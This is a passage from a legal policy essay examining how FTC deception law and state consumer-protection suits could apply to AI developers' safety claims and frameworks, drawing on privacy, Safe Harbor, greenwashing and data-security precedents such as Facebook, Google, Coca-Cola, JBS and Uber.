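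It is also hard to tell how many people kept paying for Claude because of the dispute. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reported that Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, based on credit card data covering about 28 million US consumers. But Anthropic had also released new products and run a popular marketing campaign. The data left out business customers and free users, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* noted. In June, The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) put the increase since January at 75%, which is lower than the earlier figure but suggests that the growth outlasted the news.

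Relatively few people seem to have a lasting attachment to Anthropic's principles. In a May survey of 302 American adults, only 23.9% said that Claude strongly "aligns with my values", according to Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*.

The episode shows that some users will switch products over conduct that mostly affects other people. It is weaker evidence that they would react to a false safety claim, because they were responding to a prominent political dispute involving the president. A report that a company had skipped some of its tests would probably get much less attention.

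### A risk that everyone shares

The sceptic's point is that a buyer's purchase does almost nothing to change the risk of a catastrophe, even though she would also suffer in one.

Buying from a safer developer is worth almost nothing to a customer who considers only her own survival, but it is extremely valuable to one who counts everyone's. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot market has 50 million subscribers, and that if they all moved to the safest developer, the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would fall by one percentage point. If each subscriber contributes equally, one person's move reduces the risk by one in five billion. Someone who valued her own life at $10 million should pay about a fifth of a cent for that reduction. But a one-point fall in the risk to eight billion people saves 80 million lives on average, or 1.6 for each subscriber who moves.

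Research on what society should pay to avoid catastrophe does not show which kind of person a typical subscriber is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who decides for everyone. In one set of scenarios, the planner gives up 70% or more of each year's consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. No subscriber faces that choice, because she cannot eliminate the risk by paying.

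Surveys of citizens have a similar limitation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which people in seven countries chose among approaches to regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. A person might vote for strict rules on every company and still buy the cheapest chatbot, just as many people support taxes they would not pay voluntarily.

People behave differently when they get the protection themselves. In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the optimal amount under economic theory. The guarantee probably helped, since *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports mixed results for labels that merely invite trust. But no developer can honestly guarantee that its models will never contribute to a catastrophe.

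Catastrophic risk is shared, which is a good reason to expect many consumers to ignore safety claims but doesn't prove that they do. The FTC considers how consumers are likely to behave, so a claim that attracts altruistic or frightened customers can be material even if an economist would call their reasoning mistaken.

### An invented survey

Suppose a company's sales page claims "our most powerful models are never left unsupervised". In fact, software monitors the models overnight, and employees read its alerts each morning. The FTC commissions a survey of 2,000 people who are considering a chatbot subscription. Half see the company's page, and the other half see the same page with an accurate description of the overnight monitoring instead of the claim.

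Of the 1,000 people who see the slogan, 300 think it means that a person is always watching. The other 700 think of software or don't notice the slogan. On the first page, 600 people choose to subscribe, compared with 530 on the second, a difference of seven percentage points with a margin of error of about four points.

Misleading a significant minority of people is enough for deception, so the company could not defend itself by pointing out that 70% were not misled. The FTC's statement gives no percentage for a "significant minority", but 30% should easily qualify.

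The company has a stronger argument on materiality. Under some older FTC language, the test is whether a claim would affect "the average consumer", and the average person in this survey would probably have made the same decision on either page. The FTC could reply that it now asks whether a claim is likely to affect a consumer's choice, and that the slogan added 70 subscribers per thousand people who saw it. If all 70 were among the 300 who misunderstood it, the slogan changed the decisions of nearly a quarter of the people it misled. With ten million visitors to the page, the company would gain 700,000 subscriptions, worth $14 million a month at $20 each.

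The FTC has the better argument on these numbers, but its argument would be much weaker if the slogan had changed the decision of only one person in a thousand. The 1983 statement does not settle how many changed decisions, between those two figures, are enough.

The survey is useful because it compares the misleading claim with the truth. If the FTC just asked people whether they would mind an AI company lying about its supervision, nearly everyone would say yes, and the company's expert would reasonably object that the question was leading. The company's own survey could be just as flawed if it asked subscribers only for their most important reason for choosing a chatbot, because it would miss everyone who ranked safety second.

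Another way to prove materiality is to show that a claim raised the product's price, but such evidence may be hard to find for chatbots. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people with greater trust in AI had about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, but trust did not reliably predict how much they would pay. If safety claims work the same way, they could bring in customers without letting the company charge more.

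The company's internal research may be better evidence than either side's survey. Before the Doan's advertisements ran, the pills' owner commissioned a marketing study that found the brand had a weak image and would benefit from presenting itself as more effective. If a similar memo recommended that an AI company emphasize safety to win subscribers, it would be very difficult to argue that subscribers don't care about safety.

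### Business customers and investors

Materiality is often easier to prove with business customers. Large companies commonly send their suppliers questionnaires about security and governance, and a supplier would have difficulty arguing that its answer was unimportant to a customer who asked for it. Section 5 can also protect business buyers, as in the FTC's case against Air AI.

Businesses also have self-interested reasons to care about safeguards that protect the public. A company that lets an AI agent into its computer systems needs the developer to be able to monitor and stop the agent, and the same controls would help prevent a wider disaster. The company might also face lawsuits if the agent attacked somebody else. A false claim about controls on agents is therefore likely to matter to such a company, even one that does not care about catastrophic risk.

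However, businesses do not always put safety first. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a cheaper Chinese model, to save several million dollars. Safety claims may still have been material to Lindy, which might have paid somewhat more for Claude but not millions more.

Investors care about anything that significantly affects the value of their shares, including lawsuits and new regulation. A false statement about containment could therefore be material to investors even if no chatbot subscriber would have acted differently had they known the truth.

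## Precedents on broken privacy promises and false claims to follow a code

An AI company's safety framework is much like a website's privacy policy. The company writes it, usually reserves the right to change it, and uses it to describe conduct that outsiders can't observe. The FTC has brought cases over privacy policies since the late 1990s, and those cases are probably the fullest record of how the agency treats a company's voluntary statements about itself.

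### From GeoCities to Facebook

GeoCities hosted personal home pages for more than two million members. Its sign-up form asked for optional details, such as income and marital status, which the company said it would not release without a member's permission. In 1998 the FTC alleged, in its first internet privacy case, that GeoCities had disclosed these details to outsiders, who used them to target members with advertising. GeoCities settled without admitting anything. It agreed to post a clear notice of what it collected and why, to get parents' consent before collecting information from children 12 and under, and to let members have their data deleted.

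The next case involved an accidental disclosure by Eli Lilly, the maker of Prozac, which ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine. In June 2001, an employee wrote a program to tell subscribers that the service was ending, and the message showed all 669 subscribers' email addresses to every recipient. Lilly's privacy policy said that the company "respects the privacy of visitors to its Web sites", which sounds close to puffery, but the FTC interpreted Lilly's policies as a claim that it took appropriate steps to keep information confidential. The FTC alleged that this claim was false because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, had not tested the program, and had broken several of its own written security procedures. Lilly had to set up a security program and review it every year. It paid no fine for what an FTC official called an "unintentional"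 mistake, according to California Healthline's *FTC Settles with Eli Lilly Over E-Mail Privacy Violation Charges*.

By the same reasoning, an AI company that tells the public it tests dangerous models carefully is claiming to have procedures for doing so. Its internal rules would be good evidence of which procedures it thought necessary.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, promised in its privacy policy not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003, it began renting their names, addresses and phone numbers to marketers, along with their children's age ranges and genders. Two months later, it rewrote the policy to allow this and kept renting the information it had collected under the old one. The FTC alleged that the original promise was false, that failing to notify customers of the change was deceptive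 because the old policy had promised notice, and that applying the new policy to old data was unfair. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed not to share the old data without customers' express consent.

Beales's line applies less well than it might seem to an AI company that weakens its safety framework. The FTC (2004) based the unfairness charge on the unwanted mail and calls customers would get because Gateway already had their details. Chatbot subscribers don't hand over anything comparable in reliance on a safety framework. The analogy would be closer if a company promised to guard a particular model against theft, sold a year's access to it, and relaxed the protection halfway through the year. Gateway also changed its policy without telling existing customers, whereas Anthropic announced its revisions of February 2026.

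In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of breaking a series of promises. The FTC said that when users limited their information to "Friends Only", Facebook still shared it with apps their friends used, and that its "Verified Apps" program did not certify the security of apps as claimed. Facebook agreed to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, to get users' consent before overriding their settings, and to undergo independent audits for 20 years.

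The order became final in August 2012. Four months later, according to the FTC, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a disclosure that friends' apps could receive a user's information. In April 2014, it announced that it would stop giving developers data about app users' friends, but it allegedly kept sharing this data until at least June 2018. Facebook settled in 2019 for $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance every quarter. A false certification could bring civil and criminal penalties. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

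Facebook's 2012 FTC order required privacy audits, and violating it led to a $5 billion penalty. An FTC settlement typically bars a company from repeating its misrepresentation, and once the order is final, each violation can bring a civil penalty. The maximum per violation was $16,000 in 2011 and $43,280 by 2020. An AI company might therefore pay the FTC little for its first broken safety promise but could pay far more for a second. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation, as California's demand for penalties from OpenAI shows.

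### False claims to belong to a program

Facebook also claimed to comply with Safe Harbor, a voluntary program that gave American companies a lawful way to transfer personal data from the European Union. Participating companies had to certify to the US Department of Commerce each year that they followed a set of privacy principles. A similar program, Privacy Shield, replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. An AI company that joins a voluntary safety code and advertises its membership would be making a similar claim.

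The FTC brought 39 cases under Safe Harbor, according to Dark Reading's *3 Companies to Settle FTC Charges*. Most were simple. For example, the 14 companies whose settlements the FTC (2014) made final in one batch had falsely claimed to participate. They included BitTorrent, American Apparel, and the Atlanta Falcons and Denver Broncos football teams. Under Privacy Shield, the FTC pursued four companies that had applied to join but never completed their certification. A fifth, EmpiriStat, let its certification lapse in 2018 but continued to claim participation on its website, according to an FTC blog post.

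A company's written claim to hold a current certification is easy to disprove. An investigator needs only a dated copy of the company's website and the list of members that the Department of Commerce kept. *FTC Targets Multiple Industries in International Safe Harbor Enforcement Actions* pointed out in 2014 that the FTC did not have to allege that a company had broken EU law or exposed anyone's data. It added that consumers are more likely to rely on a certification because they assume somebody has verified it. That assumption was often wrong, since companies certified themselves.

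Safe Harbor covered data from Europe, so it did little for an American fan reading the Broncos' privacy policy. The FTC charged deception anyway. This lends some support to the view that a claim can be material even if the safeguard protects other people, though the companies settled before anyone could test the point.

### Claims to follow a program's rules

Google was a member of Safe Harbor when it launched its Buzz social network in 2010, and InfoLawGroup's *FTC Takes a Big Step in Privacy Enforcement with Google Buzz Settlement* (2011) notes that it had a current certification on the Commerce Department's list. But Buzz used information that people had given Google for Gmail, and it enrolled some of them in certain features after they had clicked "Nah, go to my inbox". The Safe Harbor principles required companies to give people notice and a choice before using their information for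 a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google had given neither, and that its claim to follow the principles was therefore false. This was the agency's first case about the substance of Safe Harbor, and the agency had to investigate what Google had actually done.

The 2011 settlement barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with any "privacy, security, or compliance programs", and within a year the FTC was enforcing that clause. Google had told users of Apple's Safari that the browser's default settings would block a certain advertising cookie (a small file that tracks browsing). The FTC alleged that Google then bypassed those settings. Google had also said that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group, and complied with the group's code of conduct, which required members to disclose how they collected data. The FTC reasoned that Google's undisclosed tracking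 broke the code, so its claim to comply was false and violated the 2011 order.

Google paid $22.5 million to settle the charges about the cookies and the code, while denying that it had violated the order. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that the maximum penalty could exceed $3 billion even if only one Safari user in a thousand had seen the misrepresentation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved the $22.5 million penalty in its *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment*, partly because nobody had alleged that consumers lost money. Few people lose money because a developer skipped a safety test, so a similar argument could keep penalties low in an AI case.

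Google's penalty is the nearest precedent for enforcing an industry's own safety code, but it depended on the earlier order. A developer that falsely claimed to follow such a code could still face a deception charge under Section 5, though probably not a federal fine of that kind unless it was already under an order.

The FTC has also sued a certifier, TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and said that it rechecked every holder each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but didn't make clients update privacy policies that still called it a nonprofit, wording it had originally supplied. It paid $200,000 and agreed not to give other companies inaccurate wording. Outside assessors of AI models could be liable on the same basis if they advertised checks they hadn't carried out.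 A developer that repeated their claim would also be making a false statement.

### How a claim to follow a safety framework compares

Suppose an industry body certifies AI developers under a safety code for a year at a time. A developer whose certification expired in January but whose website still calls it "certified" in June would be in EmpiriStat's position, and the FTC could quickly prove the claim false.

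A developer that says "we follow our safety framework" is closer to Google in the Buzz case, but the FTC would have an even harder case against it. The Commerce Department administered Safe Harbor in consultation with the European Commission, so Google could not rewrite the principles or insist that it had meant something else by them. A developer can do both with its own framework. OpenAI and the Midas Project, for example, disagreed about whether OpenAI's own words required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

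A company is liable when a reasonable reading of its words is false. That rule helps the FTC less here, because few chatbot subscribers have a view on whether a "High" cybersecurity capability rating should trigger safeguards by itself.

Some parts of a safety framework are nearly as easy to check as a certification. EmpiriStat had also skipped the yearly review in which Privacy Shield members verified their own policies, and the FTC alleged that this was part of what made its claim to follow the principles false. A safety framework may say that the company will complete certain tests or publish a report before releasing a model. If the company releases a model without the report but says it follows the framework, the FTC could challenge that claim without deciding whether the model was dangerous. A commitment to keep risks "sufficiently minimized" would be much harder to check.

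### Whether the settlements count as precedent

Nearly all these cases ended in settlements, which do not set binding precedent for courts. The companies generally admitted no wrongdoing, and the FTC states in its announcements that a complaint is not a finding that anyone broke the law. The judge who approved Google's penalty considered whether the settlement was "fair, adequate and reasonable", not whether Google had deceived anyone. J. Thomas Rosch, the only commissioner to vote against that settlement, doubted that it served the public interest if Google could deny liability.

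The few cases that went further add little. In 2019, the Commission ruled against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* found the company liable for claiming to participate in Privacy Shield after its certification had lapsed, and for falsely assuring users of a survey app that the app would not collect identifiable information. The consultancy and its partners had added that assurance after half the participants refused to share their data. According to National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material*, the Commission inferred that they had meant to induce people to share their data, which supported its finding that the claim was material. An AI company that added a safety assurance after customers hesitated to buy would create similar evidence. But Cambridge Analytica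 was bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so nobody argued the other side.

The FTC alleged that RagingWire, a data center operator, kept claiming to participate in Privacy Shield for months after its certification lapsed in January 2018. RagingWire seemed ready to go to trial, a willingness that Global Data Review's *FTC ends contested Privacy Shield enforcement* (2020) called rare. The company settled in 2020, before any ruling, and agreed to hire an outside assessor if it took part in the program again. According to Wilson Sonsini (2020), three commissioners described the order as more protective than the 14 the agency had previously approved in Privacy Shield cases.

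In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Solove and Hartzog accept that more than 15 years of FTC enforcement had produced no meaningful body of court decisions. They argue that the settlements matter anyway, because companies use them to guide their own practices, much as they would use the common law, which judges build up case by case. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* (2023) cites the Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and advertising-code cases to argue that the FTC can enforce the White House AI commitments, while conceding that most of the agency's privacy cases are settlements.

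*FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* rejects the comparison to common law. It argues that the FTC's procedures differ so much from ordinary litigation that more than 50 data-security settlements have probably produced different rules than courts would have. A 1975 statute gave the agency another way to set general rules, but Szoka (2014) notes that it abandoned this route after Congress added procedural safeguards in 1980.

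Solove and Hartzog seem right about how companies behave, but companies behave this way partly because settling is cheaper than fighting. An AI developer might fight if the FTC wanted to restrict how it tests and releases its models. A developer that falsely claimed membership would probably still lose in court, since the claim is a plain misstatement of fact and the FTC can challenge it without relying on a privacy settlement. The settlements would help the FTC much less on the questions a developer would contest, such as what its framework required and whether its customers cared.

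### What a safety code would need

The FTC could enforce a safety code in this way only against companies that claimed to follow it, so developers would need a reason to join. Privacy Shield offered one by letting companies transfer European data lawfully. A safety code might need a comparable benefit, perhaps access to large customers that bought only from members.

The body running the code, rather than its members, would have to write the rules and keep the old versions. It would also need a formal procedure for joining, an expiry date for each certification, a public register, and a rule for departures. Companies that left Privacy Shield had to keep protecting the data they had collected as members, return it, or delete it. A safety code could similarly require a departing developer to maintain its safeguards on every model it had released as a member. Otherwise, a developer could leave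 the code as soon as a safeguard became expensive.

The easiest rules to enforce may not be the most important. The FTC could prove that BitTorrent lacked a certification without learning anything about how the company treated personal data. An AI developer could finish every required test on time, keep its certification current and still release a dangerous model. A rule that safeguards must be "adequate" comes closer to what the public wants to know, but the FTC would need experts to prove a violation.

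A code could reduce this problem by having an outside assessor decide whether each model's safeguards are adequate. "The assessor approved this model" is a statement of fact, even though the approval is a judgment. The approval would have little value as evidence if the assessor skipped its checks, as TRUSTe allegedly did, or let the developer help edit its findings, as the FTC alleged in the Evolv case. Facebook's 2019 order sets better terms for an assessor. The assessor must gather facts and run tests itself instead of relying mainly on what management says. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can remove it.

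## Precedents on greenwashing and distant corporate goals

Environmental claims resemble claims about catastrophic AI risk more than privacy promises do, because most of the benefit goes to the public rather than to the customer who reads the claim. Shoppers can rarely check environmental claims themselves, and many concern what a company will do years from now. Most of the recent cases come from the states. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Greenwashing Litigation Trends Update* (2026), which covers spring and early summer 2026, federal enforcement stayed muted while state attorneys general, consumers and advocacy groups kept suing.

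### The Green Guides

The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), known as the Green Guides, explain how the agency interprets environmental claims. They aren't binding, so the FTC must still prove deception under Section 5 if it sues.

The FTC's approach to broad terms is nearly the reverse of the puffery rule, under which a seller might argue that "eco-friendly" is too vague to be false. Shoppers are likely to think that an "eco-friendly" product has far-reaching benefits, and they may think that it does no environmental harm at all. Hardly any seller could substantiate all of those claims, so the FTC considers the unqualified term deceptive. A seller can fix this by narrowing the claim. For example, "Eco-friendly: made with recycled materials" is acceptable if the qualification is prominent and true, the recycled materials make the product better for the environment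 overall, and nothing else in the advertisement misleads.

A true claim can also be deceptive. In one of the FTC's examples, a manufacturer raises the recycled content of a rug from 2% to 3% and advertises "50% more recycled content than before". Likewise, a developer whose model used to refuse 2% of dangerous requests and now refuses 3% could truthfully advertise a 50% improvement.

If the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI, "safe" would be risky to use without qualification. A subscriber might take it to mean that the chatbot will not give her harmful medical advice, that strangers cannot use it to make a weapon, or both. But the guides cover only environmental claims, and a court might see "safe AI" as ordinary sales talk.

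The guides have no section on distant corporate goals. The nearest rule concerns carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts elsewhere. A seller must clearly disclose if those cuts will not happen for at least two years. By analogy, a developer should not describe safeguards it plans for 2028 in words that suggest it already has them.

### Clean diesel and bamboo

The FTC has had the most success with environmental claims it could check. It alleged that Volkswagen spent seven years advertising "clean diesel" cars as low-emission while fitting them with devices that hid their real emissions during government tests. The case covered more than 550,000 cars. Volkswagen and Porsche repaid consumers more than $9.5 billion, according to the *Federal Trade Commission's Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020).

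The compensation included the extra that buyers had paid for clean emissions and "the value of the lost opportunity to drive an environmentally-friendly vehicle". Cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people, so the settlement supports the view that a company can harm its customers by misleading them about a public benefit. It is less helpful for measuring the harm to a chatbot subscriber, because her subscription has no separate price for safety. However, a developer could easily copy the deception by giving outside testers a more cautious version of a model than the one it sells.

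Kohl's and Walmart advertised sheets, towels and other textiles as bamboo, using words such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly". The FTC alleged that the products were rayon, whose manufacture uses toxic chemicals and emits hazardous pollutants. Kohl's agreed to pay $2.5 million and Walmart $3 million. The FTC could seek these penalties because it had warned both companies in 2010 that selling rayon as bamboo was illegal and might lead to fines. A company that ignores such a warning can therefore owe a federal fine even if it has not violated an earlier order against it.

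The main dispute in the bamboo cases was over what products such as towels were made of, which a laboratory can test, so resolving it did not require defining "eco-friendly."

### Coca-Cola's recycling goals

Coca-Cola's statements were harder to test. The company said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material in it by 2030. It also planned to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold by 2030. Other statements were vaguer, such as its claim to act in ways that create "a more sustainable and better shared future".

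Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, sued Coca-Cola under the District of Columbia's consumer protection statute, which lets such groups sue on consumers' behalf. It alleged that Coca-Cola generated 2.9 million metric tons of plastic waste a year and did not intend to substantially cut its use of single-use plastic. It also alleged that Americans recycle only 8.7% of recyclable plastic, so making bottles recyclable would achieve little. The trial judge dismissed the suit, writing that courts could not be expected to determine whether a company was "actually committed" to a world without waste (quoted in Advertising Law Updates' *Coca-Cola Must Once Again Face Sustainable Lawsuit*).

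The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed this decision in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024). It held that an aspiration can mislead consumers by implying that the company is taking, or intends to take, steps that could achieve it. The court imagined a husband who tells his wife that he will do what it takes to lose a lot of weight this year, without ever intending to start exercising or change his diet. Halfway through the year, he tells her that he is doing what it takes. Both statements mislead her, even if he has eaten one salad. The court added that failing to reach a goal does not by itself make the original statement a misrepresentation.

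Coca-Cola also argued that its statements were about its values, not its goods. The court disagreed, because packaging is part of what Coca-Cola sells and the D.C. statute defines goods and services very broadly. An AI developer could make the same argument about its safety framework with more success, because a policy on testing an unreleased model is harder to describe as part of a product.

On puffery, the court thought a jury should usually decide whether reasonable people would rely on a statement. It rejected a federal appeals court's conclusion that "local" was too indeterminate to be false, even when the bread was baked entirely outside the state. Like "local," "safe" and "mitigated" have a range of meanings, but a jury could still find that a company's practice fell outside all of them.

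Earth Island offered little evidence that Coca-Cola's statements were material to consumers. Its complaint cited a survey in which 47% of consumers wanted to do business with environmentally conscious retailers. But the court was only deciding whether the case could proceed, and it acknowledged that consumers might turn out to dismiss the statements as "vacuous corporate jargon".

### JBS and "net zero by 2040"

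In 2021, the meat producer JBS committed to reach "net zero by 2040", meaning it would by then emit no more greenhouse gas than it removed or offset. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued JBS's US subsidiary in February 2024. She alleged that JBS had no viable plan to reach the target and intended to increase production.

Judge Andrew Borrok dismissed New York's suit against JBS in January 2025 but gave the state 90 days to file an improved complaint. He accepted that a promise can be actionable if the company has no plan or no intention to keep it, as Gordon and Caliendo explain in *New York Court Dismisses Suit Against JBS but Allows Attorney General*. But JBS had formed partnerships and explored ways of reducing methane. JBS had also changed "commitment to achieve" to "ambition to achieve" before the state sued. According to Advertising Law Updates' *Court Dismisses New York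 Attorney General's Lawsuit Over "Net Zero" Claims*, Borrok asked the state whether an "ambition" was actionable when a company was spending a billion dollars but did not yet know exactly how it would succeed.

The state then issued an investigative subpoena, and JBS produced documents on eight occasions. Kelley Drye's *JBS Settles NY AG Greenwashing Suit for $1.1 Million* reports the state's finding that JBS had not yet calculated its total emissions, developed a plan to carry out the commitment, or determined whether it was feasible. The equivalent documents at an AI company would be its testing budgets and launch schedules. Outsiders rarely see those, so a state with subpoena power has a large advantage over a subscriber who must write her complaint from public sources.

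The parties settled in October 2025, and JBS agreed to pay $1.1 million to a Cornell University program on climate-friendly farming. It also agreed to call net zero a "goal" instead of a "pledge", to specify any steps it told consumers it was taking, and to review its statements annually for three years, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *People v. JBS USA Food Co*. These terms govern what JBS tells consumers but don't limit its emissions. An AI developer might similarly settle a case by softening its safety framework, without testing its models any more carefully.

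Tyson Foods settled a similar case in November 2025. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organization, had challenged Tyson's claims about its plan to reach net zero by 2050 and its "climate smart" beef. Tyson paid nothing but accepted restrictions on such claims for five years, and it must support any future ones with verifiable evidence and expert analysis, according to an earlier edition of Ropes & Gray's *Greenwashing Litigation Trends Update*.

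### Slogans and other claims that failed

Courts have been less receptive to suits over slogans. In 2022, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit against the shoe company Allbirds and treated "Our Sheep Live the Good Life" as puffery, according to Linklaters' *Recent SDNY Decision Examines Greenwashing Claims*. In February 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed most of a suit over milk advertised as sustainable. The judge found the specific misrepresentation claims too vague but let the plaintiffs argue that a happy cartoon cow on a logo had deceived them, according to Mealey's *Suit Against Milk Sellers Over 'Sustainability' Claims Partly Dismissed By Judge* (2026).

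It is hard to find a principle that distinguishes the sheep case from the cow case. One reason may be that courts sometimes merge the question of whether a claim is puffery with the question of what a reasonable consumer would believe, as *Carbon Reduction Commitments and Greenwashing Liability* (2026) notes. A judge who decides both questions before trial is partly guessing how consumers think.

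Some greenwashing suits fail for reasons unrelated to puffery. Lululemon had set goals with deadlines for using sustainable materials in its clothes, and buyers sued over its environmental claims. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2025 because the buyers had not connected those claims to the higher prices they said they paid, as Mintz's *Greenwashing Lawsuit Against Lululemon Dismissed by Federal Court* (2026) explains.

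New York City also lost a suit against ExxonMobil, BP and Shell in January 2025. The trial court held that consumers who already knew that fossil fuels cause climate change could not have been misled. It also held that the companies' statements about investing in clean energy were not made "in connection with" a sale of consumer goods. The city appealed, and the appeals court had not ruled by July 23, 2026, according to Ropes & Gray. (ExxonMobil has raised free-speech defenses in related litigation.)

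AI companies could use both of the trial court's arguments. The first resembles the defense based on executives' warnings about extinction, and it should fail against a specific claim for the same reason. The second is a greater threat to AI safety suits, especially where the law covers only statements connected with a sale, because a promise about how a company will train future models may not be connected with one.

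### The rule for goals

The rulings on Coca-Cola and JBS reached opposite results, but together they suggest that a goal is actionable when it implies a present plan or practice that does not exist. The environmental cases make the older rule against insincere promises easier to apply to a company, because a plaintiff can try to show that no plan existed instead of trying to prove what an executive privately thought.

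The two courts differed on how much effort is enough. The D.C. court looked for steps that could plausibly achieve the goal, and it was willing to let Earth Island prove that Coca-Cola's recycling efforts were too small to count. Borrok gave JBS credit for spending money and finding partners, even though the company did not know exactly how it would reach net zero. Under his approach, a developer could probably defend a safety goal by pointing to a well-funded research team, while the D.C. court's approach would let a plaintiff ask whether that team's work had any real prospect of success.

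Neither decision binds a federal court in an FTC case, and neither followed a trial. The D.C. court's reasoning is more thorough, but it rests on a statute that courts must interpret generously in favor of consumers.

### "We will not deploy a model unless its risks are mitigated"

An AI developer that publishes this sentence makes a firmer statement than JBS's "ambition". A reasonable reader would infer that the company assesses each model before release, has a standard for deciding whether the risks are mitigated, and has given somebody the power to stop a launch. If the company has no such process, the sentence is probably deceptive from the day it appears, even if the company's models have never hurt anyone.

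The sentence can also be tested much sooner than a net-zero goal. Nobody can be certain that JBS has missed its target until 2040, but the developer must keep its word at every launch. Suppose it releases four models in a year, three after finishing their assessments and the fourth two weeks before its assessment ends. That one lapse might look like a missed goal, which is not enough for deception. But suppose internal emails show that the chief executive had fixed all four launch dates in advance and told employees that no test result would change them. Then the assessments could never have stopped a launch, and the practice the sentence implies did not exist for any of the models.

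The word "mitigated" is also ambiguous, since some readers will think it means the developer has eliminated the risks and others that it has reduced them to a low level. If the FTC treated the word like "eco-friendly", the developer would need evidence for each reasonable reading. It could avoid this by making a specific promise, such as not to release a model if outside biologists get substantial help from it toward making a weapon while its safeguards are on. A safeguard that blocks only one dangerous request in a hundred would not satisfy any sensible reading of "mitigated", just as a rug with 3% recycled content has little environmental benefit.

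A promise not to "deploy" a risky model may also leave out a great deal, because the developer can still train the model and use it internally. The advocacy group Mighty Earth is suing JBS in the District of Columbia over a similar gap, alleging that the company's net-zero target covers only emissions from its own operations and energy use. These are about 3% of the JBS Group's total, and the rest come from its supply chain. An ordinary subscriber might not realize that "deploy" excludes training and internal use, so the developer would be wise to say so.

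The developer's best defense would be records showing that its safety process worked. Minutes of a meeting at which its safety staff delayed a profitable launch would be better evidence than JBS's partnerships, because they would show that the company followed its own rule at some cost.

### Measuring emissions and measuring risk

The greenwashing analogy is weakest when a court has to decide whether a company's plan is good enough. Engineers can measure a car's exhaust, and accountants can estimate a meat company's emissions in tons. Accountants may disagree about which emissions to include, but Mighty Earth could still calculate how much the JBS target left out. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for catastrophic AI risk or on the level at which it counts as mitigated. Two careful experts could examine the same model and disagree on whether its chance of contributing to a catastrophe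 is one in a thousand or one in a million, and several years without a catastrophe would be consistent with both estimates.

Environmental claims also have established outside standards, which can protect a company. In February 2026, a federal judge dismissed a suit over "carbon neutral" smartwatches and credited the maker's reliance on Verra, a nonprofit that administers a widely used standard for carbon credits. The buyers argued that the credits had not produced genuine reductions, and they have appealed. An AI developer can hire outside assessors, but there is no comparable standard for certifying that a catastrophic risk is low.

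In a working paper summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing*, Nelly Elsayed compares "AI washing" to greenwashing and recommends standardized measurement and third-party audits to address it. AI washing usually means exaggerating a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. An auditor can often check such claims by looking at the product, but a small chance of catastrophe is much harder to audit.

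The lack of a credible way to measure a risk can help or hurt the developer, depending on who has to prove what. A developer that says it has mitigated a risk must be able to substantiate the claim, which it can't do without a credible way to assess that risk. When the developer only states a goal, the plaintiff has to show that the plan for reaching it is missing or hopeless. A developer with a serious-looking plan could reply that nobody knows how to prove it inadequate. A plaintiff would therefore do better to challenge "we have mitigated this risk" than "we aim to mitigate it".

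## False security assurances, and California's suit against OpenAI

Claims about computer security are easier to check than claims about catastrophic risk, because an investigator can establish whether a company encrypts its customers' calls or reviews who looks at their data. The FTC has brought cases over false security claims since the early 2000s. California's suit against OpenAI applies the same law of deception to a developer's statements about containing and monitoring its own models.

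### Uber, Zoom and GoDaddy

In November 2014, journalists reported that Uber employees were looking up riders' trips. Uber replied that it had a strict policy against this and that specialists closely monitored employees' access to the data. According to the FTC's 2017 complaint, Uber introduced an automated monitoring system in December 2014, stopped using it within a year, and then, for more than nine months, rarely checked employees' access. A developer that announced a monitoring system for its AI agents and later stopped reading the alerts would be in a similar position.

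Uber also said it stored personal data securely. An engineer had posted a key to some of that data on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and in 2014 an intruder used it to access more than 100,000 names and driver's license numbers. Uber settled with the FTC in August 2017. Three months later it revealed a much larger breach, which it had discovered during the FTC's investigation and kept secret for a year. The FTC replaced the settlement with a stricter one that exposes Uber to penalties if it fails to report certain future incidents. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing the investigation.

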